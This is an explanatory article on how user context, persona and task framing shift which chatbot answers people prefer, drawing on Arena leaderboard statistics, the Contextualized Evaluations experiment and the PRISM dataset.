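# How user context, persona and task framing change which chatbot response people prefer

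## What a preference judgement is and where context enters it

In a preference judgement, a person says which of several chatbot answers to a prompt they prefer, or rates each one. Developers use these judgements to train chatbots, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. The judgements depend on context as well as on the answers, although developers and leaderboards use them as information about the answers. Context here means anything beyond the prompt and the answers that could affect the judgement, such as who is asking and what they want to do with the reply.

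*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "Is coffee good for you?" One answer might list antioxidants and mental alertness and recommend two or three cups a day, while another might begin with caffeine's effect on blood pressure and tell readers with hypertension to check with a doctor. A healthy adult may find the first answer useful and the second fussy, but someone with high blood pressure has good reason to prefer the second. A rater who sees only the prompt and the answers gives a context-free rating, and has to guess which of these people is asking.

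### From votes to scores

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two or more answers and chooses between them. The best-known source of such comparisons is the website Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, two models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". Visitors who can't decide can keep chatting before they vote. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they asked for comparisons rather than scores because it is hard to hold a large, varied crowd to one grading rubric, while picking the better of two answers needs no shared scale. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models.

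*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the useful record for training as someone preferring output A to output B for prompt P. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to many such records so that it gives higher scores to the answers people chose. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Leaderboards and training overlap because a company that tests an unreleased model on Arena's site receives conversation data to help improve it, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

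Both uses commonly rest on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model, as Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, point out. On a leaderboard each chatbot gets one number, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Fitting the formula means finding the values of θ that make the observed votes most probable. Suppose raters compare two models 100 times, and A wins 50 comparisons, B wins 30 and 20 end in a tie. Under the rule in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post from LMSYS, which then ran the site, each tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A therefore has 60 wins to B's 40, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the difference in θ is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. Putting 0.41 back into the formula gives a 60% chance that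 A wins. Arena reports its scores on a chess-style scale where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one, so this difference would be about 70 points.

With only two models, the formula just restates the win rate, but with three or more it can also predict the win rate for a pair nobody has compared. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2, and B beats C at the same odds, the formula multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time.

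A reward model uses the same formula, but it scores one answer to one prompt instead of a whole chatbot. In its ordinary form, neither version has a term for the person who voted, and what a single score means when voters want different things is a separate problem. LMSYS replaced chess's Elo method, which gives recent games more weight, with this formula on the grounds that most chatbots on the site do not change from month to month. The formula also assumes that the voters do not change, which is much less obvious.

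### Four places where context enters

High blood pressure in the coffee example is a fact about the person, as are age, expertise, cultural background and values. The same person can also have different goals. A nurse might ask about coffee to decide on her own breakfast or to write a leaflet for patients, and want a different answer each time. Gârbacea contrasts a software engineer who is debugging live code with a student meeting the same concepts for the first time. These two people differ in both expertise and goal, which often vary together in real data.

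History covers the earlier turns of a conversation and any memories the chatbot has stored from previous conversations. Someone who mentioned their blood-pressure tablets two messages ago can reasonably expect the answer about coffee to take them into account. Side-by-side data contain fairly little history. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns in the votes that Chiang and colleagues describe, and Arena's *FAQ* still warns that earlier conversation may not carry over when the pair of models changes.

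Task framing is how somebody describes the task to the user who writes the prompt or to the rater who judges the answers. A rater asked "Which answer is safer?" could easily choose a different one of the two coffee answers than a rater asked "Which answer is more useful?" The wording can also bias the rater more subtly, for example by suggesting that a more personal reply is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of answers that draw on a user's stored memories, avoided that suggestion in its instructions and asked participants which reply they would prefer to receive.

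A preference judgement also depends on whether the rater asked the question. Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, and the 87 participants in the memory study judged replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Malaviya and colleagues instead recruited outside raters to judge answers to other people's questions. Askers know their goal and usually know the relevant facts about themselves, while outside raters know neither unless someone supplies them. However, several outside raters can judge the same pair of answers, which lets researchers measure how far they agree, whereas askers mostly write different prompts and so see different answers. Askers are also not always better judges, since they may not know a relevant fact about themselves, as when someone with undiagnosed hypertension confidently votes for the cheerful answer about coffee.

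An asker's context thus influences their vote, but the record of the vote usually includes little of that context. The public log of Arena votes up to August 2024 contains the two models, the vote, the time, the language and some labels for the type and difficulty of the prompt. It has no field for why the person asked, so an analyst cannot recover the context that influenced the vote.

### Changed choices, adapted answers and chance

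Suppose outside raters prefer the cheerful coffee answer in 60% of comparisons, but in 45% once an experimenter introduces high blood pressure into the study. The drop could have quite different causes.

The raters may have changed their choice between the same two texts. To show this, the experimenter must generate the texts once and show them to raters with and without the extra information, keeping everything else the same. Any reliable shift in their choices then comes from how raters judge the texts.

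The drop may also occur because the texts have changed. If the experimenter tells the chatbots about the blood pressure as well, each writes an adapted answer, and the raters compare two new texts. The drop may then reflect one chatbot's greater skill at using a medical detail, even though the raters' taste has not changed. That would be useful to anyone choosing a chatbot, but it is a finding about the chatbots rather than the raters. Malaviya and colleagues separate the two effects by giving the context to nobody, to the raters alone, or to both the raters and the chatbots. In the memory study, the answers differ by design because the same model replies twice to each query, once with access to the user's memories and once without. A participant who picks the reply without memories has stated a preference between two texts and has not changed their mind.

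The drop could also be chance. With 100 comparisons, a true win rate of 60% could appear as anything from roughly 50% to 70% through sampling error alone. Individual people are also inconsistent, which is usually measured by repeat agreement, or how often the same person prefers the same answer when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged identical queries and replies, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%) and reversed or dropped their preference in the rest. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. With only ten participants, the true overall rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower.

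Repeat agreement also limits how well anyone could predict such choices. Suppose a person leans towards one answer and picks it with probability p on each occasion, independently. The two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p = 0.8. Someone who knew every participant's leaning would therefore predict about 80% of single votes correctly, and fewer if leanings are strong on some pairs and weak on others. An experiment that reports a large effect of context needs to show that raters switched more often than they would when repeating the same comparison with the context unchanged.

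These explanations are harder to tell apart outside the laboratory. In 2023 the March version of GPT-4 scored 1201 on the LMSYS leaderboard and the June version scored 1152. The site's users or their prompts may have changed after the older version left in late June, the older version may have gained from never facing the models that arrived later, or users may really have preferred it. LMSYS put the March version back online, and its win rates held up over the first 1,000 new votes, which supports the last explanation.

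*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides much better evidence that judges themselves can change. The researchers started with 1,795,852 blind Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 that compared two models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, the closest the data come to following one voter. The models stayed the same, but the prompts, and therefore the answers, were new each time. The rise remained after controlling for the prompts' language, difficulty and content. However, the log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so what people asked may have changed in ways it didn't record.

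Over the same months of 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Voters became harder to satisfy, but their preference between the models didn't change. Judging whether either answer is acceptable is different from judging which is better, and an analyst who tracked only acceptability would have concluded that the models were getting worse.

### Margins, winners and ranks

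Leaving out ties can change the margin between two models without changing the winner, so readers need to know how ties were counted to interpret a win rate. In the example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, leaving out the ties gives A 62.5% of the remaining votes and raises its lead from about 70 points to 89. Arena publishes a version of its text board with ties removed. In mid-November 2026, the gap between first and fourth place was 24 points on that version and 19 on the version that includes ties, but the makers of the top eight models appeared in the same order on both.

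Context can change a model's win rate without changing which model raters prefer overall. If model A's win rate falls from 60% to 52% when raters learn who asked, the information has a sizeable effect, but A still wins. A fall from 52% to 48% is half as large but reverses the result. The number of reversals therefore depends at least as much on how closely matched the models were as on the influence of context.

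Changes in rank deserve even more suspicion, because the top models on a leaderboard are often nearly equal. On the board of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, which the formula converts to a win rate of about 51%. Its lead over tenth place was 26 points, or a win rate of about 54%. Arena therefore prints a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. The model in fourth place in mid-November had a spread from third to tenth.

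Even such ranges can be too narrow. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated models with known true ranks to test the bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Its intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time when no models were truly tied, but only 66% when some were.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied the same weakness by altering votes chosen for maximum effect. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three or deleting five was enough to put a different model in first place. Altering fewer than 1% of the votes, chosen the same way, could also substantially change the order of the whole leaderboard, whereas random changes barely affected it.

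## Telling raters who asked the question and why

"Is coffee good for you?" is an underspecified query because it leaves out something a good answer depends on, such as the asker's health, expertise or purpose. Malaviya and colleagues ran the founding experiment on telling raters these missing facts, which they first posted in November 2024 and published in a journal the following year. The six chatbots they compared are long out of date, but their findings about raters may hold up better, and later studies have repeated parts of the design with newer models.

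### How often questions leave something out

Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare chatbots, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, sort the queries into types, which could overlap. It labelled 76% open-ended, meaning that many detailed answers would do ("Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?"), 19% subjective and 18% incomplete ("What is the best team in the league?"). It labelled 27% closed, meaning that they had a short, definite answer, and only 2% ambiguous, meaning that they had several readings.

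The 76% may overstate how often important information is missing, because someone who asks an open-ended question may be happy with any of several good answers. The study's next step gives a stricter count. Three models each classified whether a query needed context, and all three marked 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it. Missing information is also common in factual questions. An automatic classifier in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) flagged between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in four widely used question-answering datasets as missing information.

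Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, set out mathematically why this matters for preference judgements. Let Δ be how much better the first answer is than the second. A rater who does not know the context z behind a prompt x has to average over the possibilities:

Δ(x) = Σ p(z | x) · Δ(x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the probability of context z given the prompt, and Δ(x, z) is the first answer's advantage for someone in that context. Suppose the cheerful coffee answer is 1 point better than the cautious one for a healthy reader and 3 points worse for a reader with high blood pressure. The two answers are equally good on average when the chance of high blood pressure is 25%. A rater who guesses 20% picks the cheerful answer and a rater who guesses 30% picks the cautious one, even though they agree on what each reader needs. Telling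 raters who is asking should therefore make them agree more. Whether it also changes the majority's choice depends on how far the real asker differs from the one most raters had imagined.

### Contexts made of follow-up questions

Malaviya and colleagues wrote each context as a list of questions that a chatbot might have asked before responding, with the user's answers. For someone making a pumpkin pie for the first time, the questions cover diet, the number of servings and the time available. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote up to ten questions per query, with possible answers to each. The researchers picked one model's list at random and kept only the questions that all three models rated important, an average of 9.3 per query. GPT-4o then chose one answer to each question so that the answers were consistent with each other.

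As a check, 251 people from the recruitment site Prolific assessed the lists for 154 of the queries, with three people on each. Three models had unanimously rated all the questions important, but the people, by majority vote, found about 76% of them important. They considered about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

### Three settings and 2,700 ratings

The chatbots in each pair had adjacent ranks on the Arena leaderboard at the time (third and fourth, fifth and sixth, and nineteenth and twentieth). Because they were so closely matched, raters' preference between them could easily reverse.

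Three people judged each of 100 examples for every pair of chatbots in each of three settings: no context, context for the raters, and context for both raters and chatbots. They chose one of the answers or a tie and explained why, giving 2,700 ratings in total. For each pair, five language models also judged all 1,881 queries as simulated raters, and no model judged a pair that included itself.

Raters who received the context also received a different task. Human raters first checked whether each chatbot's answer satisfied each item on the list, about 18 checks for nine items, and only then gave an overall preference. Simulated raters were told to choose the answer that incorporated more of the constraints and was most relevant and complete, instead of the better answer. Any difference between the settings therefore mixes the effects of knowing the asker and the new task framing.

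### Who won

The table shows the majority verdicts as percentages, leaving out examples on which no verdict had a majority.

| Pair (A vs B) | Who received the context | People: A / B / tie | Simulated raters: A / B / tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o vs Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 40.2 / 48.8 / 11.0 | 39.1 / 53.0 / 7.9 |
| | Raters only | 40.9 / 50.5 / 8.6 | 53.7 / 46.0 / 0.3 |
| | Raters and chatbots | 52.7 / 33.0 / 14.3 | 68.1 / 31.8 / 0.2 |
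| Claude 3.5 Sonnet vs Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 58.8 / 37.5 / 3.8 | 47.4 / 47.1 / 5.6 |
| | Raters only | 45.9 / 36.5 / 17.6 | 44.9 / 54.6 / 0.6 |
| | Raters and chatbots | 55.6 / 24.4 / 20.0 | 75.3 / 24.5 / 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B vs Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 38.8 / 54.1 / 7.1 | 55.2 / 39.2 / 5.7 |
| | Raters only | 36.7 / 50.0 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 52.9 / 0.4 |
| | Raters and chatbots | 49.4 / 34.5 / 16.1 | 63.9 / 35.9 / 0.2 |

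When the answers stayed the same, adding context reversed the winner in all three pairs for the simulated raters but didn't reverse it in any pair for the human raters. One of the simulated reversals is weaker evidence because Claude and Llama were nearly tied to begin with. The human raters' preferences reversed in two of the three pairs, but only when the chatbots had also seen the context and written new answers. Those reversals may therefore reflect how well GPT-4o and Gemma followed a list of nine requirements.

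Malaviya and colleagues leave this distinction out of their headline claim. Their example of a reversal, GPT-4o overtaking Gemini, comes from the setting in which the answers changed. In a July 2025 summary, they again report that context can flip rankings, without separating human raters from simulated ones.

Chatbots write different answers when they know who is asking. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), a study of questions about recovery from opioid addiction, five models gave patients and caregivers at least 15% less knowledge, but offered them more support and used simpler language. The amount of knowledge stayed the same for practitioners.

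When both chatbots had the context, people declared a tie in 14% to 20% of examples, while simulated raters almost never did. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people saw little difference between two answers that both covered the list well, while simulated raters counted items and chose a winner based on small differences.

### What about 85 examples can show

The published percentages imply that between 80 and 93 of the 100 human examples in each setting had a majority verdict. With 85 examples, a win rate near 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. One chatbot's lead over the other has a margin of about 20 points, because moving a vote from one to the other changes the lead by two votes. The change in that lead between two settings has a margin of about 28 points if the settings are independent samples, and perhaps somewhat less if they share questions.

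When only the raters received the context, the leads among human raters changed by 1, 12 and 2 points, all far inside that margin. The leads among simulated raters changed by 22, 10 and 22 points. In each pair, the human data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect as large as the one on the simulated raters. Context reversed no human verdicts, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't matter to people.

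The changes after the chatbots also received the context are somewhat more reliable. GPT-4o gained 28 points on Gemini, and Gemma gained 30 on Jamba. Both gains are about twice their standard error, just past the usual threshold for significance. Claude gained 10 points on Llama, which could easily be chance.

With 1,881 queries, the margin of error on a lead among simulated raters is about 5 points, so two of the three simulated reversals are too large to be sampling error. But more queries cannot correct a bias that the simulated raters share. Even without context, they preferred Gemma to Jamba, while people preferred Jamba, and they showed no preference between Claude and Llama, while people favoured Claude by 21 points.

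Many choices may also have changed even though the win rate stayed stable. If context moved 15 examples towards GPT-4o and another 15 towards Gemini, the totals would stay the same. Some changes probably cancelled out, because each query came with a different invented asker and there is no reason for all of them to favour the same chatbot. The published totals don't show how often this happened.

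### Other tests with the answers held fixed

People respond to context when it determines which answer is better. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to generate pairs of answers, with one context favouring the first answer and another favouring the second. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the version about vitamins and the dish's history, and a student entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales. In a check on 100 samples, people chose the intended answer 97% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion and 95% when it was a described scenario. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a simulated rater, chose the intended answer 90% and 75% of the time, respectively, on the full test set.

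These pairs were easy by design, since each answer matches one of the contexts. Two chatbots that know nothing about the asker will often both write generic answers, so knowing who asked gives a rater little reason to switch from one to the other. That would explain why people followed context so reliably in this check, while raters' overall preferences changed so little in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues.

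The closest recent replication uses simulated raters and real users' profiles. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 queries from the logs of a large Chinese chatbot service, each with a short profile of the user that included details such as age group, region, education and how often they press "like" or "dislike". Seven chatbots answered each query with and without the profile, and a model trained on users' choices compared the two versions. The model chose the version written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it wasn't given the profile itself, and in 54.8% when it was. Giving the model the profile therefore had a modest effect, reducing this preference by almost 8 points without reversing it.

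Hong and colleagues also included a control that Malaviya and colleagues lacked, in which the simulated rater saw a scrambled profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of the shift, so most of the effect came from matching the profile to the right user. The remaining 43%, about 3 points, appeared even when the information was wrong, so some of what looks like sensitivity to the asker is apparently a reaction to seeing any profile.

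Averages over users can also hide larger effects on some of them. In Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues' *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a simulated rater scored the safety of the same health and financial advice with and without a profile of the person receiving it. Professionals in those fields wrote the profiles, which ranged from low to high vulnerability. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 without a profile. With one, the score stayed at 5 or rose slightly for people at low risk and fell to 3 for people with several problems at once, such as debt combined with illness or isolation. The researchers did not check the scores against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The rater also scored each answer on its own, and a profile could lower two answers' scores equally without changing which one is preferred.

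### Agreement and reasons

According to the formula from Pitis and colleagues, context should make raters agree more. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of raters who gave the most common verdict. An example scores 100% if all three people agree, 67% if two do and 33% if all differ. When only the raters received the context, human agreement rose from 71% to 75% for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 66% to 71% for Claude and Llama, and from 71% to 74% for Gemma and Jamba, but none of these gains was statistically significant. When the chatbots had the context too, only the gain for Claude and Llama, almost 9 points, was significant. The simulated raters' gains ranged from 3 to 11 points and were all significant.

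These percentages imply that, without context, all three raters agreed on 77 of the 300 examples and gave three different verdicts on 53. When only the raters had context, they all agreed on 93 and split three ways on 32. Across all the pairs, agreement rose by about 4 points, with a margin of error between 3 and 4, so context probably does improve agreement among people slightly. Agreement without context was low, however. For Claude and Llama, the raters were unanimous on 18 of 100 examples and split three ways on 20. If they had chosen at random, calling a tie a fifth of the time, they would have been unanimous on about 14 and split three ways on about 19.

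Part of the improvement may come from the checklist. When people had the context and one answer met more of the listed requirements than the other, their agreement was 77% to 83% by the same measure. Malaviya and colleagues report this as a gain of 9 to 15 points over no context, but the baseline figures are identical to those for the simulated raters. Agreement would also be higher on these examples simply because the answers visibly differ.

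Context also changed the reasons raters gave. GPT-4o sorted their written explanations into surface features, such as style, tone, formatting and length, and content, such as correctness, relevance and completeness. Explanations based on surface features became 5 to 7 percentage points less common when raters had the context. However, the content category included how well an answer followed the context, and the raters had just completed a nine-item checklist on that. Some of them would have mentioned the checklist items regardless of what had decided their choice. The result fits the idea that raters fall back on style when they don't know what the asker needs, but the experiment can't separate that from the effect of adding the checklist.

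### Whom a default answer suits

A chatbot's answer can suit some people better than others even when the chatbot knows nothing about who asked. For each of twelve attributes of the asker, such as age, income and culture, Malaviya and colleagues collected up to 1,000 queries where the attribute mattered but the query didn't reveal it. GPT-4o answered the queries without context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer was for each kind of asker. The answers scored higher for Western cultural contexts than for others, for middle and high incomes than for low ones, and for young and middle-aged adults than for children or the elderly. They also scored higher for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts.

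The paper calls this a potential bias, and the caution is justified because the finding rests on one model's ratings of another. People also rated 25 queries for each of three attributes. Their ratings correlated with the simulated ones at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the claim about better-off users has the least support. Most participants in the human studies came from the United States and Britain, which makes them questionable judges of what suits other cultures.

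Later studies support the cultural part by examining the answers directly. *LUCid* (2026) reports that models assumed the asker was in the United States or elsewhere in the West in most answers to location-dependent questions, and did not ask where the person was. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three open models favoured Anglophone norms by 22 to 26 percentage points when they wrote freely without cultural information, but the gap was between −1 and 11 points when they chose from a list. Users elsewhere therefore have to supply context that Anglophone users can leave out.

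The lean is not uniform. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that models gave sums of money in US dollars 80% of the time, but gave distances in Germany, Japan, Russia and China only in metric units. Defaults seem to follow the most common convention in writing on a topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared models' default metaphors with those they wrote for particular countries. The defaults for death were closer to the American versions than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones, but no single culture was closest across all the concepts. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) found that defaults sometimes match the country where the model was made, and that models could often work out a user's background but still failed to use it.

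None of these later studies asked people in the less favoured groups which answers they prefer. Someone in Nairobi may dislike an answer that gives prices in dollars, or may barely notice. If they do dislike it, raters in Britain and America who see no context are unlikely to penalise the answer for it.

### Invented askers and borrowed questions

Models wrote every context in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, under instructions to ask follow-up questions whose answers would change the response. The filter then kept only the questions that all three models rated important, so the experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary asker's circumstances matter. GPT-4o also chose the answers to these questions, and nobody matched them to how common people with those circumstances are. If it gave half the coffee drinkers high blood pressure, for example, the win rates would not reflect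 the preferences of real coffee drinkers.

The amount of context is also unusual, since few real conversations are likely to yield nine clear answers before the chatbot replies. Kempermann and colleagues assumed an ordinary user would volunteer at most five facts in a first message. When they added five facts to the prompts, safety scores for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the scores without profiles. Asking users for more context does not always help. In one round of a small health study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the chatbot's clarifying questions, and some took them as rhetorical. In an earlier round with other versions of the chatbot, all or nearly all participants had answered.

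The raters in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment were also judging on behalf of someone else. Outsiders did this well in a study by Hong and colleagues, where ten annotators who saw the conversation and two answers, but no profile, matched the user's own choice in 82.7% of 800 pairs. However, the researchers had screened the pairs for a recognisable reason to prefer one answer. In some cases they also assumed the user's preference because the user had asked the chatbot to regenerate an answer. Profiles helped simulated raters on this test mainly when the answers differed in style. They did not help overall when the task was to recognise the user's state or underlying need, perhaps because the conversation already contained the clues.

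Simulated raters can be even less accurate when the users are invented. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that suggests ways to tailor a report to the reader. Simulated raters given an invented user's profile preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. Five real users liked around 60% of each kind, although all five preferred the finished personalised report to a generic one. In later interviews with 21 users, simulated raters predicted the users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common rating.

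*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) found a similar gap. Automated scoring favoured one chatbot, but caregivers discussing their own concerns rated it no higher overall and often found it too practical. Observers and recipients may judge empathy differently, but the gap may also arise because the automated scoring covered single replies, while the caregivers judged whole conversations.

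Answering follow-up questions may change how askers judge the replies. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, and had half of them first answer two questions about their preferences. Those people were more satisfied with the replies, spent less time checking them and more often accepted them unchanged, even when a reply broke one of the stated requirements. They missed such errors most often in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. They may have been more satisfied partly because the replies followed the preferences they had given. But the missed errors suggest that answering the questions also made them less careful, an effect that would not appear among outside raters who check each answer against a finished list.

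## People from 75 countries rating answers to their own questions

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gave 1,500 people born in 75 countries a long survey about who they were and what they wanted from a chatbot. Of these, 1,396 went on to hold 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots, writing their own prompts and rating 68,371 answers. In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, by contrast, language models invented the askers and outsiders judged the answers on their behalf. The PRISM chatbots date from late 2023 and are now obsolete, so their rankings are only of historical interest. The design is still useful because few datasets link each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it.

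### A survey and six conversations

The survey asked for demographic facts such as age, gender, religion, education and country of birth. Participants also described their values in a few sentences and wrote instructions for how a chatbot should behave. They then used sliders to show how much they agreed with statements, for example that a chatbot should give factual answers. These general wishes are their stated preferences.

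Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could write about anything. In values-guided conversations, they picked a topic important to them, such as work, religion or family. In controversy-guided conversations, they picked a topic people in their community, culture or country disagree about. Kirk and colleagues collected 3,113 unguided, 2,460 values-guided and 2,438 controversy-guided conversations.

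Up to four randomly chosen chatbots answered each participant's opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The highest-scoring chatbot then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers to each new message. Scores in these later turns were higher and closer together, as expected when the same model writes both answers, so the rankings use only the opening turn.

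Participants continued the conversation with the chatbot whose answer they rated highest. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have picked a worse chatbot because it was more fun to argue with or provoke.

The researchers told the chatbots to keep answers to about 50 words, to limit how much length affected the ratings and to avoid tiring the participants. Most answers were longer than that. The average was 89 words, and a quarter had 128 or more.

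The sample was less broad than "75 countries" suggests. The study recruited everyone through Prolific and required fluent English. People born in the United States or Britain made up 42% of participants, and 65% of all participants were white. Only 60 were born in Asia outside the Middle East, and only 18 lived there, all in Japan or South Korea. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 came from South Africa. The British and American groups roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the other regional groups can't be assumed to be representative.

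### What people asked, and which models they favoured

The three instructions changed what people wrote about. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. Abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict were more common in controversy-guided conversations, while relationships, job hunting and religion were more common in values-guided ones. In unguided conversations, people asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture.

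Instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, Kirk and colleagues scored each chatbot by the share of time a hypothetical user would spend with it in the long run. The user starts with one chatbot and repeatedly compares the current one with a randomly chosen challenger, switching with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate against it. Kirk and colleagues counted two ratings within five points of each other as a tie, which they recorded as a win for each side.

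The table shows how much some models' ranks changed when the researchers used only part of the data. Regions refer to where people were born.

| Model | Overall rank | Range across three conversation types | Range across seven regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| command (Cohere) | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| palm-2 (Google) | 2 | 2–6 | 2–7 |
| zephyr-7b (open model) | 4 | 2–9 | 2–8 |
| gpt-4-turbo (OpenAI) | 5 | 5–8 | 4–11 |
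| llama-7b (Meta) | 7 | 3–7 | 3–14 |
| claude-2 (Anthropic) | 12 | 6–13 | 6–16 |
| mistral-7b (Mistral) | 14 | 13–15 | 7–16 |

Zephyr-7b did well on prompts about controversial topics and poorly on unguided prompts, and claude-2 did the reverse. Differences between raters can't explain this, because the rankings use a subset of 1,246 people who each contributed equally to all three types of prompt. But the prompts and answers differed between types, so people may apply different standards to an answer about abortion than to one about dinner, or claude-2 may have handled abortion worse.

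Refusals are a plausible cause of the changes in rank, though Kirk and colleagues did not test this. When one participant asked how to get someone to like them romantically, two versions of Claude replied that they should not give advice about manipulating others, and the participant gave each answer 6 out of 100. Across all opening answers, refusals scored about 9 points lower than other answers of similar length and formatting. The researchers also report that when at least one chatbot refused, people chose one that hadn't in 73% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because if one of four answers is a refusal, a random choice will avoid it 75% of the time.

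The mix of prompts may also explain why PRISM's ranking differed from Chatbot Arena's. When the researchers applied the same method to Arena's votes for the 14 shared models, OpenAI's models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and zephyr-7b did significantly better. Arena's prompts included more coding and other practical tasks. But PRISM also had different raters, paid them, and asked for short answers, any of which could have contributed.

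### Regional rankings and small samples

Some regional shifts in rank look large. Palm-2 fell four places among people born in the United States, llama-7b fell seven among those born in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven among those born in Africa. On average, a model's largest move was between four and five places across regions, compared with about two across conversation types.

Sampling noise could produce much of that difference. Kirk and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and ranked the models in each. The scores of the top ten models overlapped so much that their order depended heavily on who was in the sample. A sample of 100 provides only about 14 comparisons for each pair of models, against 168 in the full data.

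At the same rate, the 60 people born in Asia would provide about 8 comparisons per pair and the 118 born in Africa about 16. The two seven-place moves therefore come from groups about as small as, or smaller than, the samples that Kirk and colleagues show to be unreliable. The American group would provide up to 46, so palm-2's fall is better supported, although a fall of four places near the top of a table may reflect a small difference in score. Each conversation type provides about 56 comparisons per pair, so the results for zephyr-7b and claude-2 are the most credible.

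A fairer test would compare each region's ranking with rankings from many random samples of the same size, and count how often a model moves as far by chance. Kirk and colleagues did not report such a test. The middle of the table also changed when they used a different ranking formula or tie threshold, while the top and bottom stayed fairly stable. A rise from fourteenth place to seventh therefore means less than it would if the models' scores were evenly spaced.

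### Taste, topic and skill

Even a shift too large to be chance might not reflect different tastes. Each person wrote their own prompts, so people in different groups rated answers to different questions. Kirk and colleagues give the example of men asking more about aliens and GPT-4 answering those questions poorly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores than women would, even if both groups would rate any particular answer the same.

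Suppose a chatbot wins 70% of comparisons about cooking and 40% of those about politics, regardless of who is judging. If Americans ask about politics 60% of the time and Australians 30%, and the rest of their questions are about cooking, its win rate will be 52% among Americans and 61% among Australians. Separate leaderboards for the two countries would show a 9-point gap caused by the topics people chose, even though their tastes were the same.

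Balancing the three conversation types removes part of this problem, but people still chose their own topics within each type. For example, participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. Kirk and colleagues tested 638 links between demographic groups and topics and found 73 that were significant at the 1% level, where chance would produce about six. The links were mostly weak. On average, demographics and conversation type together explained only 3% of the variation in whether a message was about a given topic.

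That suggests broad topics did not differ enough between groups to explain large shifts. But a single topic, such as elections, can cover very different questions. Australians asked why their country had voted against the Indigenous Voice to Parliament, and Britons asked whether the Conservatives would lose the next election. A chatbot could easily know more about one than the other, and adjusting for topic would not reveal the difference.

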